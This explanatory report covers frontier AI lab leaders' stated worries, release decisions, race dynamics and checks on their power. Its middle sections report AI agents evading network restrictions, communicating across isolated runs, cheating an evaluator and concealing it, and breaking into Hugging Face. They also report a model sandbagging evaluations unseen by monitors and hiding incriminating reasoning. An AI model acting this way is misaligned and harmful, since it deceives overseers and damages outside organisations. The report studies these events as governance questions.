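# Anxiety among the leaders of frontier AI labs, and the checks on their judgement

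## What do the heads of frontier AI labs decide, and why would anyone check them?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, and in each one a very small group decides when to train a new model, who may use it and when to hold it back. Some of these people have publicly warned that the technology could escape human control, and they continue to build it. If one of them makes a seriously wrong decision, other people need to be able to notice and act.

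### The labs and their leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all planned to attend the G7 summit in France in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*), which gives some idea of their standing. The comparable post at Meta is chief AI officer, which Alexandr Wang held in November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, has his own lab, xAI.

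Hassabis and Wang run AI work inside much larger companies and report to a chief executive. Altman and Amodei head their own companies, both of which are public benefit corporations. These are for-profit firms whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the firm affects. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI has filed for a flotation too, but Altman has put it off until 2027.

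### The decisions that reach the top

The first major decision is whether to start a training run. Pretraining, the initial stage, ties up a great deal of computing power for a long time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, WPXI reported. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab rewards successful attempts.

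A lab can then use the model for its own coding and research, months before any customer sees it. Outsiders hear little about this step, but it matters because a model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Later, when the lab decides on release, it usually also chooses which customers get the model first and which of its abilities most customers will not get at all. The lab can pause at any of these points.

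OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of the order in which such decisions arise. (OpenAI had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, by late November (thezvi, 2026, *AI #196*).) OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a level called Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human guidance.

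- In the summer, after a security incident described below, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and then resumed smaller work under tighter controls.
- On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
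- On 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, that it had held back for longer.
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra did meet the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. The most advanced cybersecurity abilities went at first to a small group of testers.

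The decisions overlap. OpenAI restarted training for Astra's successors four days before it published its verdict on Astra. It also wrote the threshold, and although it used outside testers, it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

### What sets these decisions apart

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...". He meant this as encouragement, since good choices could make the risks very small. But it is also a reason to care who makes those choices, since the risks then depend on the people choosing. Several features of the work also make their mistakes unusually serious.

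One reason to check these decisions is how many people they reach. ChatGPT was the fifth-most-visited website in the world in September 2026. Astra went from a restricted group to paying users generally on a schedule that OpenAI described as "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Any fault the tests had missed would have reached those users just as quickly.

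Test results can be hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the test's material during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Results on the model's conduct are even harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very difficult tasks along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing, and that it was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information into its visible reasoning. These findings came largely from tests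 in which staff had told the model to evade detection, and OpenAI saw fewer violations from Astra overall. Still, a chief executive who sees both results has to wonder how far to trust Astra's clean score, because it is informative only if the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere.

Competition also discourages delay. Amodei puts the usual gap between American labs at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six months to a year, according to WPXI. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It would also leave expensive equipment idle. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that each company can slow only itself, so all of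 them move faster than any thinks wise. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, and it doesn't fit easily with the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the delay. The shares had fallen the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but the announcement evidently didn't drive investors away.

Faster AI development also leaves lab leaders less time to think through their decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

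Finally, some decisions have permanent effects. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what customers have already done with it, or recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, for such decisions, control is meaningful only if someone can step in before the effects become irreversible.

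Delay is not always the safe choice, so a person with the power to block a release can also be wrong. OpenAI's case for releasing models with strong cybersecurity skills is that defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and defenders who have to wait stay exposed for longer.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI did harm with AI systems it was still testing. Between May and July, AI agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself) in its internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI says the agents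 were trying to complete their evaluations, and the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call looked into it and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

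The main part of the attack began on 8 July and was worst between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

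OpenAI later conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That qualification is partly fair, because anyone who knows what happened next will read the June alert differently from the people who received it. But chief executives have to decide without hindsight, and here about two months passed between the first signs and a proper understanding of them. Any approval Altman gave in June came while his company misunderstood what its own agents were doing.

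Anthropic had also missed incidents in its own evaluations, and it began looking for them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. It searched roughly 141,000 evaluation records and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

The episode's implications for the future are open to dispute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control either. The dates are still enough evidence on the narrower question of how well a leader can know his own company.

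### Four kinds of check

Besides missing information, overconfidence is a reason to have someone else check a leader's decisions. It can mean overestimating one's ability or control, overrating oneself relative to others, or being too sure that one's estimates are right. It also makes missing information a bigger problem, because a leader who feels sure of the facts has little reason to look for the alert that nobody passed on.

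Here, a safeguard means an organisational or legal arrangement that can inform, delay, reverse or punish a leader's decision. Tools such as monitoring software are technical safeguards. The two kinds depend on each other. A shutdown mechanism, for example, is of little use unless someone has the knowledge, time and right to order its use. That right, called stop authority, is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, as distinct from the power to advise or publish.

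People with the authority to stop an evaluation may not use it. The staff on call on 27 June evidently could have ended the evaluation, but they let it run because they did not recognise what they were looking at. A safeguard therefore depends on both what its holder may do and what its holder is likely to know. Checks on a leader come in four kinds, and one body may hold several of them.

Someone who informs can only give the leader facts or a warning, as when an engineer reports a fault or an outside tester publishes a finding. This takes the company little time, but it works only if the leader is willing to listen, and overconfidence makes leaders less willing to do so.

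When a decision requires someone else's agreement, that person can veto it before anything is done. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without the objector having to persuade anyone first. This is by far the strongest kind of check on an irreversible step, because it works before the step is taken. However, it slows decisions, and the person with the veto needs information at least as good as the leader's.

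Someone with the power to reverse a decision acts after it has been made. A board, for example, might withdraw a model or replace the chief executive who released it. How much that achieves depends on how quickly the board finds out what happened, and in the Hugging Face case the company itself took about two months to do so.

The possibility of punishment works mainly before a decision is made, because a leader who may have to answer for it has a reason to take more care. Courts and prosecutors have the power to punish. In August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into the incident. But punishment doesn't repair harm by itself, and it deters leaders least when they sincerely believe nothing will go wrong.

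## What do lab leaders say worries them?

The people who run frontier AI labs have described their worries on television, in podcasts, at conferences and in posts on X. These self-reports are the only public evidence of their state of mind, as no clinical data has been published. Only about half a dozen people are involved, so nobody can say whether lab leaders are more anxious than other executives. Interviewers also seek out such remarks. In the best-known case, the leader expressed anguish only after the interviewer explicitly asked for it.

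Most of the leaders' famous warnings are predictions about the world, such as that AI could escape human control. A leader might hold such a prediction quite calmly, so it differs from a statement about himself, such as that he sleeps badly.

### Small choices repeated at scale

The remark that news outlets quote most often comes from Altman's interview on *The Tucker Carlson Show* of 10 September 2025. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Carlson asked Altman whether he went to bed thinking that the future of the world depended on his judgement. Altman answered that he did not "sleep that well at night", and that nothing weighed on him more than the hundreds of millions of people who talk to OpenAI's model every day. He said he did not worry about getting the big moral decisions wrong, though he allowed that OpenAI might get them wrong. He lost most sleep over "the very small decisions"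 about how a model behaves.

The worry is that even a small change to ChatGPT could harm many people because so many use it. To take invented figures, suppose OpenAI slightly changes how ChatGPT turns down a request, and the new wording does harm in one conversation out of every 100,000. If 300 million people each have one conversation a day, the change harms 3,000 people daily, yet no single conversation would look alarming to the staff who approved it. Altman's own example was harmless. He had noticed people picking up language models' habit of overusing em dashes, which he had not expected when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said he always worries most about "unknown unknowns" like this, because people are at least working on known dangers such as biological weapons.

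The more famous remark came later in the interview. Carlson told Altman that he seemed "totally unbothered", said he was trying to reach "the angst filled Sam Altman", and suggested what that Altman might say about his tormented soul. Altman replied, "I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched." Taken literally, that would mean almost three years of bad nights. Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, reported that Altman laughed wryly, and Lee (2025), in *The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night*, judged that he was "only half-joking". The earlier answer is better evidence because it is milder and because Carlson, although he had raised the subject of bedtime, had not yet told Altman which emotion he wanted to see.

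When Carlson asked for specifics, Altman talked about suicide. He said that about 15,000 people kill themselves each week and that, if a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, about 1,500 of them had been talking to it. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. The estimate is rough. It assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 deaths a year, which Roytburg cites, is closer to 14,000 a week. It also counts all users who died by suicide, not only those whose deaths ChatGPT helped to cause or could have prevented. But Altman had a concrete reason to be thinking about suicide, because the parents of a 16-year-old had recently sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself.

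In October 2026 the Spanish-language news site Infobae repeated Altman's 2025 remark about sleep without giving its date. A reader could easily have taken it for a response to the Hugging Face breach, which happened ten months after the interview. Altman's later comments sound different. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) has his words "You get used to anything" in its headline. Asked how he felt about the future of AI, he said that he had had almost a decade to get ready and that he was "mostly grateful" to see more people grappling with the issues. Neither the 2025 remark nor these later comments establish how well he sleeps now.

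### Catastrophe

In 2015, years before ChatGPT, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They had time to consider the wording, and no interviewer was steering them, so the statement is firmer evidence of what they believed than anything said on a talk show. It doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was, or how they felt about it.

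Some of Altman's other early remarks are hard to interpret. He once said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", which Shin (2023) took to be at least partly a joke. He also told StrictlyVC that the worst case was "lights out" for humanity, though he was describing a possible outcome rather than predicting it. In December 2023 he told an audience that people had a lot of anxiety about AI and added, "I feel that too" (Fortune, 2023). He was explaining that he had attracted so much hostility because anxious people needed someone to project their anxiety onto, and for a while he would be that person. He had just apologised for being tired after "a long few weeks".

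The leaders state probabilities in ways that are hard to compare. Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20% in February 2025, according to Pillay. Amodei gave a conditional answer in September 2026, in an interview for the CBS programme *Sunday Morning*. He said the probability of something bad happening is very low if we build AI in the right way and very high if we build it in the wrong way (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). An overall estimate would also need the chance that the industry builds it in the right way. If "very low" means 1% and "very high" means 90%, the overall risk is about 19% if the industry has an 80% chance of getting it right, and about 46% if it has an even chance. Two people could therefore accept Amodei's answer and still disagree widely about the danger.

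Altman told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. This implies that he puts the risk from OpenAI's own work below 10%, but it doesn't show how far below, or how he would know if the risk rose. Musk's figure is twice the 10% that Altman called unacceptable, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because Altman set a deadline and Musk's figure, as Pillay gives it, has none. As reported, neither figure comes with a calculation that others could check.

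Altman spoke more personally about the Hugging Face incident. He told Fortune that it had prompted the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, and described his reaction as "Okay, we're in a different league now". He also said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values, and that he gets nervous when he hears rumours that other people think they have solved it well enough to carry on training because their model "is a nice guy".

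The title of Pillay's article comes from Max Tegmark's comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He recalled a scene in the film about Oppenheimer in which scientists watch the military take their invention away, and said that some AI chief executives were "beginning to feel that right now". Tegmark was guessing at their feelings as an outsider, and he has long argued that they are losing control of what they build. In the article, Hassabis himself talked about responsibility.

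### Their own power

In February 2025 Hassabis said that the people in charge of AI carried "a huge amount of responsibility", and "probably too much". He added that society needed to think about what kind of governing bodies it wanted. His statement is unusual because he was objecting to his own position, or at least to the amount of responsibility it carried.

Amodei made the same objection more forcefully on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, when he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said this discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation.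 His objection is therefore a political position as well as a feeling, and he could hold that position without being anxious.

He returned to the subject in the *Sunday Morning* interview, on the day he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay asking the industry to slow down. When the interviewer asked how much personal responsibility he felt, he talked mostly about institutions. He said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology. People often asked him why governments weren't building it instead, and he agreed with them, saying "I'm uncomfortable." Asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then hedged, saying he did not know about "handing over" and preferred some kind of oversight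 or joint governance, so he has not offered to give it up on terms that a government could accept now.

Altman's public position on whether AI will concentrate power has changed. In the Carlson interview he said that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies. He now thought everyone who used the technology would become more powerful, which "scares me much less", though he warned that the trajectory could shift again. He also said that he was the person to hold accountable for the moral rules in ChatGPT, because he or the board could overrule the staff who wrote them. Less than a year later, on 23 August 2026, he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

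His best-known line of 2026 is also about power, although many readers will have seen it presented as a warning about AI in general. On 15 September, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he told the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this." Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, reports that "this" was the prospect of some AI companies gaining too much power, exerting undue influence on the economy and pushing a worldview on people. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* gives the same context. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* instead connects the line to a separate remark, that it no longer takes much imagination to see how things could go wrong, which makes it a comment on the technology as a whole. The first reading is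 better supported, because Constantin and TechRadar both give the words that came just before the line. Salesforce has posted the conversation on YouTube.

Altman has both worries. He told Benioff that the two big challenges were "a loss of control accident", or something else going seriously wrong, and too much concentration of power. But he also said he was very confident that "we will get it right", and that the world should trust the companies to do the right thing. He said they would slow down or stop if safety did not stay well ahead of capabilities. These claims don't strictly conflict, since he may think the public is right to fear powerful companies in general but that his own will behave well. Still, people who fear a company's power are unlikely to be reassured when its chief executive asks for their trust.

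He had sounded more sombre two weeks earlier. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and that no intellectually honest person could look at what was happening without feeling "the weight of responsibility".

### Speed

A leader can fear that AI is moving too fast and also fear being too slow. Early in 2025 Amodei said that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", as Pillay reports. Humanity might lose control if his company built too quickly, but authoritarian countries could win if it didn't build quickly enough. Few other statements describe how the job feels from one decision to the next.

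In December 2025, Altman told Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that he was worried about the "rate of change", according to Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*. Two months later, at an event called Express Adda, he said that the takeoff (the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) would be faster than he had first thought, "and that is stressful and anxiety-inducing". He expected a faster takeoff because the technology OpenAI already used internally was speeding up the company's own research, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reported.

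In September 2026 Amodei told *Sunday Morning* that he had not fully appreciated how such rapid progress would feel once it arrived. He called the acceleration a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down, but said there was no need "to panic today".

Alexandr Wang of Meta set out the longest argument in a post on X on 22 November 2026. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Wang reasoned that if AI can help with a problem that hard, a lack of intelligence no longer holds it back. He saw the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and thought that once AI closes them, it could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor. He worried most about recursive self-improvement,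 in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build the next ones. He found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control if that process ran without constraint, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Wang's argument has some weak points. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) notes that mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote. Experimentation may also be a bigger obstacle than he allows, because a cleverer scientist still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish. But both objections matter less to his point about self-improvement, since experiments in AI research run on computers. Wang described a danger but said nothing about his own sleep or nerves. The following day, he conceded that leaders of other labs had already said much of what he wrote. He wanted to add that "this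 path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

The same fear set off a public dispute days later. Axios had reported that some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. On 25 November Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei wanted humans to keep supervising when AI helps build new models, because capabilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control or adapt to them. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". In November, at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit,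 he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

### Leaders who sound less worried

Not every technology leader talks this way. After Altman's appearance at Dreamforce, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote on X that each lab had the ability and incentive to take its own safety measures, which implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că lumea „are dreptate să se teamă”*, he argued that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind and that a lab whose models cause harm faces serious legal liability. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead expect competition to weaken the incentive to take safety measures. Zuckerberg's first argument holds only if customers can tell a well-aligned model from a badly aligned one before something goes wrong.

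Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the same conference that the industry needed no new laws, that safety was an engineering problem, and that a company should run as fast as it can but pause if it ever feels it is not in control. Outlook India's *‘Right To Be Afraid’* counts both him and Zuckerberg as opponents of a coordinated slowdown. Huang does not run a frontier lab, but his company sells chips to the firms that do.

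In January 2025, Zuckerberg said that AI becomes dangerous when a single company or government controls it, and he offered this as a reason to publish models openly. Wang has since said that Zuckerberg called on all labs, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. Wang also said that he and Zuckerberg delayed Meta's Muse model for months to put safety first. Wang is describing his own boss, but his account suggests that Zuckerberg objects more to a collective slowdown than to caution itself.

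At Google, too, the head of the AI laboratory has sounded more worried than the chief executive. In the same month that Hassabis spoke of too much responsibility, Sundar Pichai told the Paris AI summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". People closer to the research may see more to fear, or the head of a large public company may have more reason to sound calm, but two companies are too few to tell.

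Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, went furthest in dismissing the worry, saying in mid-2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving quickly. He said he was "haunted" instead by how long the industrial revolution took to reach the part of the world where he grew up.

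## Why would the job make them anxious, and are the statements sincere?

Zuckerberg oversees a frontier lab and sounds much calmer than Altman or Amodei, so the job evidently doesn't make everyone talk about fear. But a lab's leader has a lot of power over one company and almost none over its competitors, and research on stress suggests this combination could be uncomfortable.

### Strain and control

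In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that work strains people most when it demands a lot of them and leaves them little control. *Gender-specific perception of job stressors and resources*, a study of stress at work, describes control as the freedom to decide when and how to do a task and which skills to use on it. It cites several other studies in which job resources, of which control is one, softened the effects of stress.

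Chief executives have heavy demands and plenty of control, so the theory doesn't settle whether they should be under more strain than their staff. Many people assume that responsibility wears leaders down. *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of a stress management training for leaders*, a clinical trial plan, for example, lists heart disease, depression and burnout among the conditions leaders are more likely to develop.

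Sherman and colleagues, however, found that leaders had less of the stress hormone cortisol and reported less anxiety than people who led nobody (*Leadership Is Associated with Lower Levels of Stress*, PNAS, 2012). Their leaders included military officers and government officials. A second study compared leaders with one another, and those in more powerful positions had less cortisol and less anxiety. Their greater sense of control explained a significant part of the difference. These findings are correlations, though, and calm people may simply be more likely to win promotion.

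Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death*, used a neural network to estimate how old chief executives looked in photographs. They compared the change in apparent age among executives whose industries fell into distress during the Great Recession with the change among other executives, and attributed the difference to the distress. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have aged at the same rate. They found that the distress made executives look about a year older.

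Borgschulte and colleagues also examined lifespans, using data on chief executives since the mid-1970s. They found that an industry shock cut life expectancy by 1.1 years, while laws that protect a company from hostile takeover raised it by two years. The 2021 version of their study put the loss from a shock at 1.5 years, so the exact figure is uncertain. That version covered 1,605 chief executives of large American companies, according to NBER's *Workplace Worries Take a Toll on Chief Executive Officers* (2021).

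The two sets of findings are compatible. Sherman's team compared leaders with other people and with less powerful leaders, while Borgschulte's team compared chief executives with each other. A chief executive could normally be calmer than his staff and still age faster in a terrible year.

Inside their own companies, lab heads fit Sherman's pattern. Amodei should also benefit from the protection that lengthened lives in the takeover study, since he and his co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Their industry isn't in distress either, at least in the sense of collapsing sales. But lab heads can't control how fast their rivals move, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that they don't always control their own models. If a sense of control keeps powerful people calm, one would expect these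 limits on their control to make lab heads anxious. However, none of these researchers studied lab heads, and a cortisol test can't distinguish worry about human extinction from worry about next quarter's sales.

### The race as a game

Game theory can show how two labs might both continue even though both want to slow down. Suppose each lab decides whether to slow down or continue without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below represent everything each lab's leader cares about, including public safety and profit, and higher numbers are better.

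| | Lab B slows | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

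The 4 is the most doubtful number in the table, because it is right only if a leader would rather race ahead alone than slow down together. Someone who thinks a careless race could kill everyone might value winning it at only 2. Lab A would then prefer to slow if B slows, since 3 is better than 2, but would still continue if B continues. If A believes that B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. So if both leaders are afraid enough, neither lab is tempted to cheat, and each will slow if it has good reason to think the other will too.

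Even with the original numbers, the labs can do better if they play repeatedly, as they do with each new generation of models. Suppose each lab slows for as long as the other does, but continues forever once the other has cheated. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the first round, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round. Let w be the weight a lab gives each round compared with the one before, allowing for the chance that there won't be another. The later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w), which is at least as large as the gain when w is one third or more, so even quite impatient labs could keep the bargain.

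But the threat of retaliation works only if there is a later round. If AI that builds better AI could put one lab permanently out of reach, a meaningful next round becomes less likely, which lowers w. The labs would then find it hardest to cooperate when they had the most to fear from racing.

Verification matters for a similar reason. If a lab can cheat for three rounds before anyone notices, it collects its extra gain three times before it loses anything, and the weight needed to keep it honest rises from 0.33 to about 0.69, or to about 0.83 if it can cheat for six. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites in 1987. Missiles are easier to count than software improvements, although the data centres needed for large training runs are hard to hide.

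An agreement also becomes more fragile as more labs join. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that they all do is 81% with two labs and 59% with five. But Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten the Western lead. If so, an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI could hold until another lab caught up.

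The 0 for slowing alone may also be too low. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a lab that pauses by itself could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Anthropic suffered no such losses, at least at first, when it postponed its next model in November. But a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause they describe.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

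The leaders have made a version of this argument themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He did not ask them to stop training models.

He said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. He thought labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him even though it had done little economic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this forecast as a worry and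 did not explain how he arrived at the time frame.

Amodei explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

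His plan has three steps, each addressing a difficulty in the game. The first is for every frontier lab to accept embedded evaluators, who are testers from outside organisations working inside the lab with access close to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The third is for democratic governments to bring in the remaining players, as far as possible, through talks with authoritarian governments.

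Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call within days, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. He also said that the labs could begin without waiting for an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei had asked for such exemptions because rivals that coordinate may break that law. The governments that would have to take the third step were less supportive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping linked the proposal to a "Cold War playbook".

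In the sequel he published in November, Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By contrast, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, would pause research as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about that.

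### Three ways to read the warnings

The simplest interpretation is that the leaders mean what they say. If so, we would expect them to have voiced the same fears before they had anything to sell, and to be willing to lose money to reduce the danger. But the warnings may be advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, or a bid for favourable regulation, because strict rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. In that case, we would expect the warnings to grow louder around share sales and new laws, and the company never to spend much on acting on them. Both motives may also be at work. If a leader is really afraid but his fear also serves his company, we would expect him to act on it mostly where the company can afford to.

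Racing to build more powerful AI is, by itself, poor evidence that a leader's warnings are insincere. In the game above, a leader who would much prefer a joint slowdown still continues when he can't count on his rival. Many critics, though, begin with the contrast between what the leaders say and what they do. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, an article for Fortune, Umoh asks what it means to warn of catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful. She writes that at some point a warning has to change what the company does, which is a reasonable demand.
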